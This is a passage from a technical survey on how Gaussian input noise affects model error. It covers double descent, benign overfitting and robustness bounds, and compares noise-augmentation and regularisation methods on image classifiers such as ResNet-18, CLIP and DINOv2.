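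With fewer examples than features, many coefficient vectors fit the training data exactly. The usual choice is the shortest one, called the minimum-norm fit. It recovers only the part of $w$ that lies in the $n$ directions spanned by the training inputs, on average a fraction $n/d$ of $\|w\|^2$. Its expected clean error and squared length are

$$R_0 = \zeta^2 + \Big(1-\frac nd\Big)\|w\|^2 + \frac{\zeta^2n}{d-n-1}, \qquad E\|\hat w\|^2 = \frac nd\|w\|^2 + \frac{\zeta^2n}{d-n-1}.$$

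*Least Squares Regression Can Exhibit Under-Parameterized Double Descent* (Li and Sonthalia, 2023) gives the limits of these formulas for large $n$ and $d$ on both sides of the peak. The exact values for the running example are as follows.

| Training examples | Clean error | Added by noise | Perturbed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.05 | 0.11 | 2.17 |
| 50 | 2.52 | 0.38 | 2.90 |
| 90 | 11.10 | 2.73 | 13.83 |
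| 110 | 12.11 | 3.03 | 15.14 |
| 200 | 2.01 | 0.50 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 1.11 | 0.28 | 1.39 |
| unlimited | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

At $n = 99$, 100 and 101 the averages are infinite, although any single training set gives a finite error. With 20 examples, noise adds less than it does with unlimited data, because the model has learned only a fifth of the signal and its coefficients are small. From $n = 110$ upwards, the perturbed error is 1.25 times the clean error because $\zeta^2$ and $\|w\|^2$ are equal here, so the ratio of the two would not show any effect of limited data.

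This pattern is usually called double descent because researchers often vary the size of the model instead of the amount of data. As the number of features grows past $n$, the test error peaks and then falls a second time. It falls because the minimum-norm fit spreads the label noise over more directions, so smaller coefficients are enough to match the noise.

Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, point out that the fitted label noise adds equally to the clean error and to the squared length of the coefficients. Without label noise there is no peak, and for $n < d$ extra examples lower the clean error and raise the squared length by the same amount.

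Sun and colleagues also looked for a link between error and gradients in neural networks. Their gradient measure combines the size of the gradients with how well they align across examples, so it is not the same as sensitivity. In a small network that compresses and reconstructs sparse inputs, this measure had a correlation of 0.98 with test loss across 22 training-set sizes, and both peaked at 500 examples. At the largest training-set size, however, the network did slightly worse than a constant prediction, which has zero gradient. Among language models with equal parameter counts but different depths and widths, the correlation was at least 0.95 for models with 10 million parameters or more, but slightly negative at 1 million.

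The peak can occur away from $n = d$. Li and Sonthalia studied training sets in which a fraction $\pi$ of the inputs vary in every direction and the rest lie along one fixed line. The peak then occurs at $\pi n = d$, presumably because the examples on the line provide almost no information about the other directions. In another example, a ridge penalty moves the peak to a larger $n$. They also found cases in which the length of the coefficients, and therefore the noise term, peaks but the total test error does not.

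### Overfitting that is harmless only on clean inputs

A model can sometimes fit noisy labels exactly and still predict well on clean inputs, which is known as benign overfitting. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) distinguishes the label noise a model has stored from the label noise that affects its predictions. For minimum-norm least squares, overfitting is benign if and only if the noise that affects predictions vanishes.

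When a model has fitted label noise, input noise can greatly increase its test error even if its clean error is low. Suppose one feature with variance 1 determines the target, with a coefficient of 1, and 10,000 irrelevant features each have variance 0.001. With 100 examples and label noise of variance $\zeta^2 = 1$, the minimum-norm fit uses the irrelevant features to match the label noise. These features barely vary on clean inputs, so the clean error is only about 3 per cent above its minimum. But their squared coefficients add up to about 10, so input noise with variance $\sigma^2 = 0.25$ per feature, which is mild for the useful feature, adds about 2.5 to the error through the irrelevant ones.

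In general, when a model uses features of variance $\lambda$ to fit label noise, the fitted noise adds $\sigma^2/\lambda$ times as much to the noise term as to the clean error. If a model fits its training labels exactly, a low clean test error is therefore weak evidence that it will tolerate noisy inputs.

### Memorising labels makes the average slope steeper

Dohmatob (2021), in *Fundamental tradeoffs between memorization and robustness*, proved a lower bound on sensitivity for models that fit noisy labels too closely. Let $R_\star$ be the lowest test error that any model could achieve, which equals the label-noise variance, and let $R_{\text{train}}$ be the training error. The bound is

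$$\sqrt{E\|\nabla f\|^2} \;\gtrsim\; (R_\star - R_{\text{train}})\,\sqrt n,$$

where $\gtrsim$ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. If the training error stays below the best possible test error by a fixed amount, the root of the average squared gradient must grow at least in proportion to $\sqrt n$. The sensitivity, which is its square, must then grow in proportion to $n$.

The reason is easiest to see for a linear model whose inputs have length 1. If the coefficient vector has length $B$, the training and test errors typically differ by at most about $B/\sqrt n$. The test error cannot be below $R_\star$, so if the training error is $g$ below $R_\star$, $B$ must be at least about $g\sqrt n$. For neural networks, the proof also uses a version of the Poincaré inequality for the sphere.

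The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer in two simplified forms. In a random-features network, the hidden weights keep their random initial values and training changes only the output weights. A neural tangent model replaces the network with its linear approximation in the weights. The theorem assumes that the inputs are uniform on the unit sphere, that the targets contain label noise, and that the fitted function is a weighted sum of one fixed function per training example, as in minimum-norm and ridge fits. For infinitely wide networks, $n$ must also be smaller than $d$. For neural tangent models with $k$ hidden neurons, $\sqrt{n/k}$ replaces $\sqrt n$. Dohmatob leaves fully trained networks as an open problem.

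The radius of the sphere affects how the bound compares with the least-squares formulas. Rescaling the inputs so that each coordinate has variance 1 divides the gradient by $\sqrt d$, so the bound grows as $\sqrt{n/d}$. The minimum-norm formula gives the same growth when $n$ is well below $d$, because the fitted label noise then gives the coefficients a squared length of about $\zeta^2n/d$.

For ordinary least squares with $n > d$, the average training error is $\zeta^2(1 - d/n)$, so the gap $R_\star - R_{\text{train}}$ is $\zeta^2d/n$. This gap shrinks faster than $\sqrt n$ grows, so the bound does not imply that more data make the fit steeper.

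To test the theory, Dohmatob fitted both kinds of network to artificial data with up to about 3,000 examples and measured the gradients at 500 random points. The measured slope rose at least linearly with the predicted quantity. In networks of finite width, it also had sharp peaks that tracked those in the test error. For neural tangent models, the main peak was at $n = kd$, where the number of examples equals the number of trainable weights. Stronger label noise made the peaks higher, and a ridge penalty flattened them.

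This line of research began in 2020, when Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj conjectured that any network with one hidden layer of $k$ neurons that fits $n$ noisy labels must have a maximum slope, or Lipschitz constant, of at least about $\sqrt{n/k}$. Shmalo (2026) proved this for ReLU networks, up to a logarithmic factor, in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*. *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists related bounds on the maximum slope for other input distributions and for common classification losses.

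For random noise, the average slope is more informative than the maximum slope, because a function with a narrow spike at each training example can have a large maximum slope but be flat almost everywhere else. Shmalo also constructs a network with $2n$ neurons that fits $n$ well-separated examples while its maximum slope stays below a constant, so fitting noisy labels does not always require a steep function. The $\sqrt n$ growth in Dohmatob's theorem depends on how the simplified networks fit their data.

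### Noise in the training inputs as well

So far, the training inputs have been clean. Kausik and colleagues studied minimum-norm regression with exact targets and noisy inputs in both training and testing. Their clean inputs lie in a low-dimensional subspace, but the noise affects all $d$ coordinates. As before, the test error is the error on clean inputs plus a term proportional to the squared length of the weights. When the clean training data grow in proportion to $n$, the error on clean inputs is of order $1/n^2$ and the weight term is of order $1/n$, so the weight term makes up nearly all of the test error.

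The weight term again peaks at $n = d$, even with the best level of training noise. Noise in the training inputs penalises large weights, as a ridge penalty does. But when $n$ is close to $d$, a single draw of the noise hardly varies in some directions, so it barely penalises large weights in those directions.

Kausik and colleagues measured the harm from overfitting by comparing the fitted model with the one that minimises the training error averaged over all possible noise draws. When there are more examples than features ($n > d$), the fitted model's test error is higher by a fraction $c/(1-c)$, where $c = d/n$. This is 11 per cent at $c = 0.1$, 100 per cent at $c = 0.5$ and 900 per cent at $c = 0.9$. For $n < d$ the fraction is $1/(c-1)$, if the total squared size of the clean data grows more slowly than $n$. Overfitting therefore adds little to the test error only when there are far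 more examples than features or far fewer. In the second case the signal is also very weak compared with the noise.

They tested the theory with linear denoisers trained on CIFAR images and tested on CIFAR and two other image datasets. When they reduced the images to 25 to 150 principal components, the predicted errors were within 1 per cent of the measured errors on average. The predictions were less accurate for the original images, but the peak remained.

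Adding copies of the training images with new noise has the same effect as increasing $n$, which helps when $n$ is already above $d$. But with 1,000 CIFAR images of 3,072 pixel values each, the first extra copies move the fit towards the peak and can raise the error.

### Fresh noise and fixed noise

Whether the noise changes during training also matters for neural networks. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Generalization in Adversarial Training via the Bias-Variance Decomposition*, trained a large convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise of $\sigma$ from 0 to 1. They either drew fresh noise each time an image appeared or added noise to each image once, before training. They trained networks on separate halves of the data and used the differences between the networks' predictions to estimate squared bias and variance across training sets on clean test images.

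With fresh noise, the bias rose steadily with $\sigma$ and made up most of the error. The variance rose and then fell, peaking near the noise level where the network could no longer fit the noisy training images almost perfectly. With fixed noise, both bias and variance rose steadily over the whole range.

This is probably because a network can memorise fixed noise. Two training sets contain different noise, so networks trained on them learn different accidental patterns, and the differences grow with $\sigma$. With fresh noise, there is no single noisy version of an image to memorise, so the network has to give the same answer over a region around each image. Once the noise is too strong for it to do so everywhere, its predictions become smoother and vary less between training sets.

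Linear regression without label noise produces curves of the same shape. Fixed input noise acts like label noise, because the noisy inputs no longer determine the targets exactly. With $n = 110$, $d = 100$ and $\|w\|^2 = 1$, the variance over training sets is $V\sigma^2/(1+\sigma^2)^2$, which rises from 0 without noise to 1.8 at $\sigma^2 = 0.25$ and 2.8 at $\sigma^2 = 1$. Training on unlimited fresh noise is equivalent to ridge regression with penalty $\sigma^2$. Its variance peaks at about 0.08, near $\sigma^2 = 0.3$, and falls to 0.06 at $\sigma^2 = 1$. The analogy is incomplete, because a linear model cannot fit fresh noise perfectly at any level above zero.

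Yu and colleagues also saved the fixed-noise images as JPEG files, but compression probably does not explain why the variance curves have different shapes.

### When correct extra examples raise the clean error

In a minimum-norm fit, extra training examples can increase the clean error even when their targets are exactly correct, as Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) showed in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*.

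Their example has three features with true coefficients $(\theta_1, \theta_2, \theta_3)$. With $(0, 0, 1)$ as the only training input, the minimum-norm fit, which is the shortest coefficient vector that fits the data, is $(0, 0, \theta_3)$. If the input $(1, 1, 0)$ is added with its correct target, $\theta_1 + \theta_2$, the minimum-norm fit divides this target equally between the first two coefficients. When $\theta_1 = 1$ and $\theta_2 = 0$, those coefficients change from $(0, 0)$ to $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, so the first moves closer to its true value and the second moves further away.

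The effect on the clean error depends on the feature variances $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. Before the extra example the clean error is $\lambda_1$, and afterwards it is $(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2)/4$, so it rises if $\lambda_2 > 3\lambda_1$. For general coefficients with a positive sum, it rises when

$$\lambda_2(\theta_1 - 3\theta_2) > \lambda_1(3\theta_1 - \theta_2).$$

Correct extra examples can raise the clean error because the minimum-norm rule penalizes coefficients equally on every feature, whereas the clean error gives more weight to features with high variance. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that this cannot happen if all features are uncorrelated with equal variance, or if the training inputs span every direction, as they do with enough varied data. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training also shrank as the number of labelled images grew.

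Unlabelled inputs can remove the loss in clean accuracy with fewer labelled examples, because they reveal the feature variances. A method called robust self-training fits an ordinary model to the labelled data and uses its predictions as targets for the unlabelled inputs. It then trains a second model on both sets, requiring its output to stay the same when the inputs change in ways that should not affect the answer. For linear regression with exact targets and unlimited unlabelled data, Raghunathan and colleagues proved that the second model's clean error is never higher than the first's.

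In the three-feature example, the corresponding fit still matches both labelled examples. Of all the coefficients that match them, it uses those whose predictions on typical inputs are closest to the first model's. The table uses $\lambda_1 = 0.04$ and $\lambda_2 = 1$. Its last column leaves out the third feature, which contributes equally to every fit.

| Fit | Coefficients on features 1 and 2 | Clean error | Added by Gaussian noise, $\sigma^2 = 0.25$ |
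|---|---|---|---|
| One example | (0, 0) | 0.040 | 0 |
| Two examples, minimum norm | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.260 | 0.125 |
| Two examples and unlabelled inputs | (0.96, 0.04) | 0.002 | 0.231 |
| True coefficients | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.250 |

The unlabelled inputs almost eliminate the clean error, but the noise term rises because the more accurate coefficients are also larger. The extra inputs remove the loss caused by limited labels, but the trade-off that exists with unlimited data remains. The theorem avoids this trade-off because it applies only to input changes that leave the true function's value unchanged, whereas Gaussian noise in linear regression changes that value.

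Adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of CIFAR-10 networks from 95.2 to 87.3 per cent. Robust self-training with 500,000 unlabelled images raised it to 91.8 per cent, and raised accuracy under attack from 45.8 to 58.5 per cent. Training on randomly rotated and shifted images instead did not lower clean accuracy, which was 95.1 per cent, compared with 94.6 per cent for standard training. Adding unlabelled images raised it to 95.8 per cent.

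Yu and colleagues measured how much such gains in adversarial training come from lower bias and how much from lower variance over training sets. Adding unlabelled images reduced both, while starting from an adversarially pre-trained network mainly reduced the bias. Stopping training early reduced the variance but slightly increased the bias, which was already the larger part of the error.

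## Training with noise and penalties on sensitivity

Noise augmentation lowers the whole perturbed error, while other training methods lower one or two of its terms. The methods differ in how much computation they need and in how a network can lower the training loss without becoming more accurate on noisy inputs.

### Noise augmentation

With squared error, noise augmentation minimises

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n E_\delta\,\big(y_i - f(x_i+\delta)\big)^2,$$

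which is the perturbed error measured on the training set. Drawing fresh noise for each image adds almost no computation. The objective contains every term of the exact split, so it does not depend on the noise being small. For small noise and a flexible model, it reduces to Bishop's slope penalty. Its main weakness is that a network trained only on noisy inputs never sees a clean one, so nothing in the objective directly rewards clean accuracy.

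The average over $\delta$ is exact only with unlimited noise draws. Dhifallah and Lu (2021), in *On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training*, studied what happens when each training example has $\ell$ fixed noisy copies. Their model is a random-features network, in which training adjusts only the output weights $w$ and leaves the random hidden weights $F$ alone. With many copies, training is equivalent to fitting the clean inputs with a modified activation function and the added penalty

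$$a\,\|Fw\|^2 + b\,\|w\|^2,$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the noise level and the activation function. This is the exact split again. The modified activation gives the average output under noise, and the penalty is the noise variance of the output. Its first part comes from the linear response of the network to its input and its second from the nonlinear response of the hidden units. The derivation relies on an unproved conjecture that the features behave like Gaussian variables, but simulations with a few hundred input dimensions match the predictions closely.

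The number of copies also moves the double-descent peak, as it did for the linear denoisers. With $\ell$ copies, the test error peaks when there are $\ell$ hidden units per training example.

### Jacobian penalties

A Jacobian penalty lowers the slope term without adding any noise. Hoffman and colleagues minimise

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|J(x_i)\|_F^2\Big],$$

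where $\ell$ is the ordinary training loss. If that loss is half the squared error, setting $\lambda = \sigma^2$ gives exactly the slope term for noise of level $\sigma$. Estimating the norm from random directions keeps the penalty affordable even with many classes.

For classifiers, the Jacobian penalty matches noise augmentation less closely. Under cross-entropy, input noise hardly raises the loss on a confidently classified image, so noise augmentation does little to reduce the slopes there. The Jacobian penalty applies to the raw class scores and has the same weight for every image, however confident the prediction.

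A network can also reduce this penalty by shrinking all its scores. Halving every score cuts the squared Jacobian norm to a quarter, but the highest score remains the highest, so no answer changes at any noise level. Cross-entropy discourages this because it rewards confidence, but the Jacobian norm can still fall by much more than the robustness improves. On handwritten digits, the penalty cut the norm by a factor of 30, from 32.9 to 1.1, while clean accuracy stayed at about 99 per cent. Accuracy under noise improved more than with weight decay or dropout, the two standard ways to limit overfitting, but the smaller norm doesn't imply that the network withstands 30 times as much noise.

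On ImageNet, the penalty made a ResNet-18 network more robust to adversarial perturbations but produced no visible gain under random noise. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that the network may already have been robust to such noise. Another possible reason is that the penalties were 10 to 100 times weaker than in the experiments on smaller images. A third is that the penalty acts on the slope at the clean image, which may not predict the network's response well at the distances random noise covers. For a flat boundary in 150,528 dimensions, random noise that often changes an answer is about 390 times as long as the smallest adversarial step that does so.

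### Noise inside the network

Noise can also enter at the hidden layers. Noise added to one layer acts as input noise for the remaining layers, so it penalises the slope of the output with respect to that layer. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues, in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* (2020), derived the combined effect. For half the squared error, independent noise of level $\sigma_k$ at each layer adds approximately

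$$\frac12\sum_k \sigma_k^2\,E\,\|J_k\|_F^2,$$

where $J_k$ is the Jacobian of the output with respect to layer $k$ and layer 0 is the input. By the chain rule, the slopes of the later layers appear in more of these Jacobians than those of the earlier layers, so the noise flattens the later layers most.

The formula leaves out higher-order terms. In networks with 256 units per layer, Camuto and colleagues found that these terms were smaller than the main penalty before training and over the first 100 steps. Networks trained with the explicit penalty had nearly the same test loss as networks trained with noise. In another experiment, networks were trained to fit a sum of sine waves of ten frequencies, and noise made them favour the lower frequencies.

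Only the term for layer 0 concerns noise in the input. Rescaling a ReLU network's weights can shrink the other terms without changing its function. Suppose one hidden unit computes $\max(0, x)$ and the output multiplies it by 2. Hidden noise of variance $\sigma_1^2$ then adds $4\sigma_1^2$ to the output variance. If the hidden unit instead computes $\max(0, 10x)$ and the output multiplies it by 0.2, the function is the same but the added variance falls to $0.04\,\sigma_1^2$. The slope with respect to $x$ is still 2, so the network's sensitivity to input noise is unchanged. Weight decay discourages such rescaling by penalising large weights. Noise proportional to each unit's activation, which Camuto and colleagues also consider, removes the benefit of rescaling, because scaling up the activation scales up its noise.

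Hidden noise costs almost nothing to compute, but input noise is the more direct choice when the inputs are what will be noisy.

### Noise on patches

Patch Gaussian, which Lopes and colleagues introduced in 2019, adds noise to a randomly placed region of each training image. According to Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues, it improves robustness to common corruptions while keeping clean accuracy the same or sometimes raising it.

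For a linear model, adding noise in patches has the same effect on the expected loss as adding weaker noise to the whole image. If a patch covers each pixel with probability $q$, the noise adds $q\sigma^2\|w\|^2$, the same as noise of variance $q\sigma^2$ on every pixel. Any advantage of patches must therefore come from nonlinearity. One plausible source is that every training image contains both clean and noisy regions, so the network still trains on clean detail while learning which parts of an image are reliable.

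### Aligning clean and noisy outputs

Another group of methods trains on clean images as usual and adds a loss that penalizes differences between the network's responses to an image and to a noisy copy of it. Passing both versions through the network roughly doubles the computation.

Stability training penalises the distance between the features of a clean image and those of its noisy copy, where features are the values in the last layer before the class scores. The average squared distance is the squared smoothing shift plus the noise variance, both measured on the features. The penalty applies to every change in the features, including changes that could never alter the model's answer.

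*Diverse Gaussian Noise Consistency Regularization for Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* compares predicted probabilities instead. Its penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the clean and noisy predictions, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Each noisy copy of an image gets its own noise level, drawn uniformly between 0 and a maximum, so the network cannot specialise in one level. A couple of copies per image are enough in practice.

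For small noise, this divergence equals the slope term of the cross-entropy expansion. It has no curvature term because the clean prediction is the target, so the residual that would multiply the curvature is zero. The divergence needs no labels, but it cannot correct a wrong clean prediction. It is also zero for a network that gives every image the same prediction, so the ordinary loss on clean images is needed to prevent that outcome.

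Nguyen, Gamboa and colleagues (2024), in *Training More Robust Classification Model via Discriminative Loss and Gaussian Noise Injection*, align whole classes instead of individual images. Their loss has three parts. Two pull the clean and noisy features of each class to within a radius $\delta_v$ of the same class centre, and the third pushes that centre at least $\delta_d$ away from every decision boundary. Noise can move features within that radius without penalty. If $\delta_d$ is larger than $\delta_v$ and all three parts reach zero on the training set, every clean and noisy training image is on the correct side of the boundary by at least $\delta_d - \delta_v$.

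The requirements on the radius and the distance are both needed. Nguyen and colleagues prove that a network can satisfy either one alone by rescaling its features and adjusting the last layer to compensate, without changing any prediction. Shrinking the features makes the classes more compact but brings them closer to the boundaries, so rescaling cannot satisfy both.

### Five methods on the same networks

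Nguyen and colleagues compared these approaches on CIFAR-10, on photographs of house numbers (SVHN), and on their own collection of 1,897 road photographs labelled as dry, wet or icy. They used ResNet-18 for the first two and a smaller network, MobileNetV3, for the roads. The training noise had $\sigma = 0.06$ for CIFAR-10, 0.15 for SVHN and 0.157 for the roads. The table gives accuracy on clean test images and on images with noise close to the training level.

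| Training method | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 noisy | SVHN clean | SVHN noisy | Roads clean | Roads noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 92.7 | 64.9 | 95.7 | 66.4 | 96.8 | 59.3 |
| Noisy images only | 89.6 | 89.8 | 93.4 | 91.6 | 91.6 | 95.0 |
| Clean and noisy images | 91.5 | 90.1 | 95.3 | 91.6 | 96.3 | 95.4 |
| Stability training | 91.1 | 89.1 | 96.0 | 91.5 | 96.1 | 92.9 |
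| Class alignment | 92.7 | 91.2 | 96.1 | 92.5 | 97.4 | 95.5 |

Compared with training on clean images, training only on noisy images raised accuracy under noise by 25 to 36 points and lowered accuracy on clean images by 2 to 5 points. Adding the clean images back to the training set recovered 60 to 90 per cent of the loss with almost no change in noisy accuracy, so most of the trade-off was avoidable.

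The road results show the cause most clearly. The network trained only on noisy images got 91.6 per cent of clean images right, but 95.7 per cent of images with noise of $\sigma = 0.118$, slightly less noise than it was trained on. Noise cannot add information about the road, so the network must have failed to use some of the information in the clean images, presumably because it was not trained on any.

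Class alignment had the highest noisy accuracy on all three data sets, and its clean accuracy equalled or exceeded that of ordinary training. The same ResNet-18 architecture can therefore classify both clean and noisy images more accurately than it did after training on a mixture of the two. The remaining clean loss from mixed training, about one point on CIFAR-10, was thus also due to the training method and not a necessary result of improving noisy accuracy.

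Some of the differences are small. The road test set has about 380 images, so class alignment's lead over ordinary training on clean roads is two images. On CIFAR-10, the difference in clean accuracy between the two is six images in 10,000. The reported spreads come from repeated noise draws, so they don't include the variation between training runs. Class alignment also used extra losses on the clean features that no other method used, and these may account for much of its clean accuracy.

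Stability training was less reliable at noise levels outside its training range. On CIFAR-10 with noise of $\sigma = 0.078$, about 30 per cent above the training level, its accuracy fell to 84.6 per cent, while mixed training reached 89.0 per cent.

### How many training images need noise

Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, adding noise to 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of them, at $\sigma = 0.1$, 0.3 or 0.5. They trained the network ten times for each combination, with 100 passes through the data each time. The network trained without noise reached about 93 per cent accuracy on clean images.

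Making 5 per cent of the training images noisy substantially improved accuracy on noisy test images, and most of the gain came by about 10 per cent. Clean accuracy barely changed at that share, and the losses from strong noise came mainly at higher shares.

The mixture formula predicts this plateau for a network that can tell noisy images from clean ones, because the best answer to each kind of image then does not depend on how common that kind is. Training only requires enough examples of both, and 10 per cent of this training set is 4,500 noisy images.

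The same reasoning helps explain the fall in clean accuracy. Each noisy image in this experiment replaced a clean one, so only 11,250 clean images remained at a noisy share of 75 per cent, and none at 100 per cent. The network can still learn much of what it needs for clean images from mildly noisy ones, but it learns less from strongly noisy ones. Nguyen and colleagues' mixed training kept all the clean images and lost about a point or less. When noise can be generated freely, it is therefore better to add noisy copies to the clean images than to replace them.

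Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues also found a higher test loss after training at $\sigma = 0.5$ than at the lower levels, and suggest that such strong noise may over-regularise the network. But they tested each network at the same noise level it was trained on. The images at $\sigma = 0.5$ contain less information, so the loss would be higher even for the best possible classifier. Testing for over-regularisation would require comparing networks trained at different noise levels on the same noisy images.

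### Matching the training noise to the test noise

Tahmassebpur and colleagues at Cornell University found that digit classifiers did best when the training and test corruption matched. The theory predicts this because the best predictor $g_\sigma$ is different for every noise level. The researchers replaced each pixel with a random value with probability $p$, and trained networks at 21 levels of $p$ from 0 to 1, with 20 runs at each.

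If the test level is unknown, they recommend training at about $p = 0.65$, which gave the highest accuracy averaged over all test levels from 0 to 1. This average weights nearly intact digits the same as digits that are almost pure noise, so someone who expects mostly light corruption should train at a lower level or a mixture of levels.

At every level of training noise, these networks were most accurate on clean digits, unlike the road network trained on noisy images. This is probably because the networks learned different things. If a network compares an image with a template for each class, random pixels only make the comparison less reliable, so a clean image is always easier to classify. A deep convolutional network trained on noisy photographs may come to depend on the noise, for example by scaling its internal signals to suit it.

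Under very heavy corruption, the comparison with class averages is all that remains. In Tahmassebpur and colleagues' formula for very wide networks, an image $x$ goes to the class $i$ with the largest value of

$$x \cdot (\bar x_i - \bar x),$$

where $\bar x_i$ is the average clean image of that class and $\bar x$ is the average of all classes. When training images are almost pure noise, they are interchangeable apart from a trace of signal, and averaging over many of them recovers only the class averages.

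Linear regression leads to the same rule. The coefficients that minimize error under noise are $(\Sigma + \sigma^2I)^{-1}\Sigma w$, which approach $\Sigma w/\sigma^2$ when the noise is much stronger than the inputs. $\Sigma w$ is the covariance between the inputs and the target. If the target is 1 for class $i$ and 0 for the others, this covariance is proportional to $\bar x_i - \bar x$.

When fewer than about 90 per cent of the pixels were random, trained networks used more complicated rules. The loss of clean accuracy can still be modest. With 80 per cent of the training pixels replaced, accuracy on clean test images was at least about 70 per cent for digits, clothing and Japanese characters.

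The theory also predicts how much extra data is needed to offset noise. The signal-to-noise ratio of the class scores is proportional to $(1-p)^2$ times the number of pixels times the number of examples per class. Halving $1-p$, the share of pixels that survive, therefore requires four times as many examples to keep the ratio the same. At $p = 0.97$, the measured ratio grew as the product of examples and pixels raised to the power 1.03, compared with a predicted power of 1. The extra pixels came from enlarging the digits, which adds no detail but gives the network more independent noise values to average over.

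### When both accuracies rise

The theory for unlimited data predicts that the first step from the clean-optimal model towards the noise-optimal one reduces clean accuracy. With limited data, training with noise can lower both clean and noisy error, because it also reduces the errors in the fitted coefficients.

The 100-feature regression example, where fresh training noise acts as a ridge penalty, shows how large this effect can be at $\sigma^2 = 0.25$.

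| Training examples | Training | Clean error | Perturbed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | least squares | 2.01 | 2.51 |
| 200 | with noise | about 1.46 | about 1.68 |
| unlimited | least squares | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| unlimited | with noise | 1.04 | 1.20 |

Training with noise lowers the clean error by more than a quarter when there are 200 examples, but raises it by 4 per cent when data is unlimited. The penalty always makes the coefficients too small on average, but it also reduces the effect of label noise on them, and with few examples this benefit outweighs the bias.

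The Jacobian penalty followed the same pattern when Hoffman and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10. It raised clean accuracy from 26.6 to 30.0 per cent with 30 training images per class, but lowered it from 76.8 to 75.4 per cent with the full training set. Both changes are larger than the reported uncertainty.

Sensitivity can be misleading as a general measure of a model's quality. On the full CIFAR-10 training set, dropout gave this network its highest clean accuracy, 80.7 per cent, but raised the Jacobian norm from 115 to 184.

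These results suggest three reasons for a loss of clean accuracy. The first is too few clean training images, as in the networks trained only on noisy images. The second is a training method that leaves both clean and noisy accuracy below what the network could achieve. The third is that useful detail is too fine to survive the noise, and the model cannot use it on clean images while ignoring it on noisy ones. Only the third is the trade-off in the linear theory, and the full-data Jacobian result is the clearest evidence for it here. A Jacobian penalty flattens the response at the clean images themselves, so the network cannot avoid losing clean accuracy by treating noisy images differently.

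### Other kinds of corruption

A model that is robust to Gaussian noise is not always robust to other corruptions. Nguyen and colleagues tested their road networks on images with 20 square patches masked, with ten vertical stripes masked, and with the resolution reduced to a third.

| Training method | Clean | Patches masked | Stripes masked | Low resolution | Patches masked, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
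| Clean images only | 96.8 | 89.9 | 84.4 | 92.4 | 27.7 |
| Noisy images only | 91.6 | 80.2 | 76.2 | 86.6 | 74.0 |
| Clean and noisy images | 96.3 | 87.9 | 88.0 | 91.8 | 78.6 |
| Stability training | 96.1 | 81.0 | 86.6 | 96.1 | 54.1 |
| Class alignment | 97.4 | 94.1 | 90.4 | 95.8 | 82.7 |

Training only on noisy images lowered accuracy under all three corruptions. The loss at low resolution was 5.8 points, barely more than the 5.3 points lost on clean images. The losses under masked patches and masked stripes were larger, at 9.7 and 8.2 points, so the noise training did additional harm there. Keeping the clean images in the training set removed most of that harm, and under masked stripes the mixed training gave higher accuracy than ordinary training.

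Stability training improved accuracy at low resolution but reduced it by 9 points when patches of the image were masked. Lowering the resolution removes fine detail, and a network that ignores fine noise probably relies less on that detail. Masking instead removes whole regions and leaves the rest sharp.

Fog and low contrast are harder for noise-trained networks. *Diverse Gaussian Noise Consistency Regularization* notes that an earlier method, which trains with a fixed level of noise and averages its predictions, performs poorly on both. The paper gives no figures with this claim, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

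The example of two Gaussian classes suggests why training with noise can make a model more vulnerable to fog. Noise moves the best weights away from narrow, precise features and towards wide ones. This protects the model against changes to fine detail, but fog mostly changes the wide features of an image, such as overall brightness and large areas of light and dark. Suppose fog lowers the wide feature by one standard deviation (1 unit) in every image and leaves the narrow feature unchanged. The noise-optimal rule's accuracy without noise then falls from 93.2 to 84.1 per cent, while the clean-optimal rule still gets almost every answer right.

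Low contrast may do harm in a different way, by bringing the features of all classes closer together. A network that has learned to treat small differences as noise may then ignore those that remain between classes.

### Large pretrained vision models

Large vision models learn from far more images than the networks above, usually without special training for Gaussian noise. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) tested two widely used models, CLIP and DINOv2. CLIP learns to match photographs with their captions and can classify images from the class names alone. DINOv2 learns from images without labels and needs a linear classifier trained on top. Gaussian noise lowered CLIP's accuracy by 5.4 points to 86.6 per cent and DINOv2's by 4.4 points to 89.7 per cent. These figures are probably for Food101, a collection of food photographs, because both models usually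 score lower on ImageNet. DINOv2 was more accurate both with and without noise, although the two models used different kinds of classifier.

Stronger noise still causes large losses. ImageNet-C grades the severity of each corruption from 1 to 5, and *SwordBench* (2026) reports that Gaussian noise visibly lowers CLIP's accuracy from level 3. Of 19 corruptions, the only ones that consistently lowered accuracy across different models were Gaussian noise and shot noise, which is random variation in the number of photons a camera collects. In *Towards Better Generalization via Distributional Input Projection Network* (2025), a medium-sized vision transformer's accuracy fell from 69.1 per cent at $\sigma = 0.2$ to 54.8 at 0.5 and 35.0 at 1. The paper's training method raised these figures by 0.2, 0.1 and 1.1 points.

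Newer models are improving on corrupted images in general. *DINOv3* (2025), which presents the successor to DINOv2, reports the best result on ImageNet-C among the models it compares. That score is an average over all the corruptions, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement is on Gaussian noise. A model called PE scored slightly higher than DINOv3 on two sets of difficult but uncorrupted photographs, so the ranking depends on what makes the images hard.

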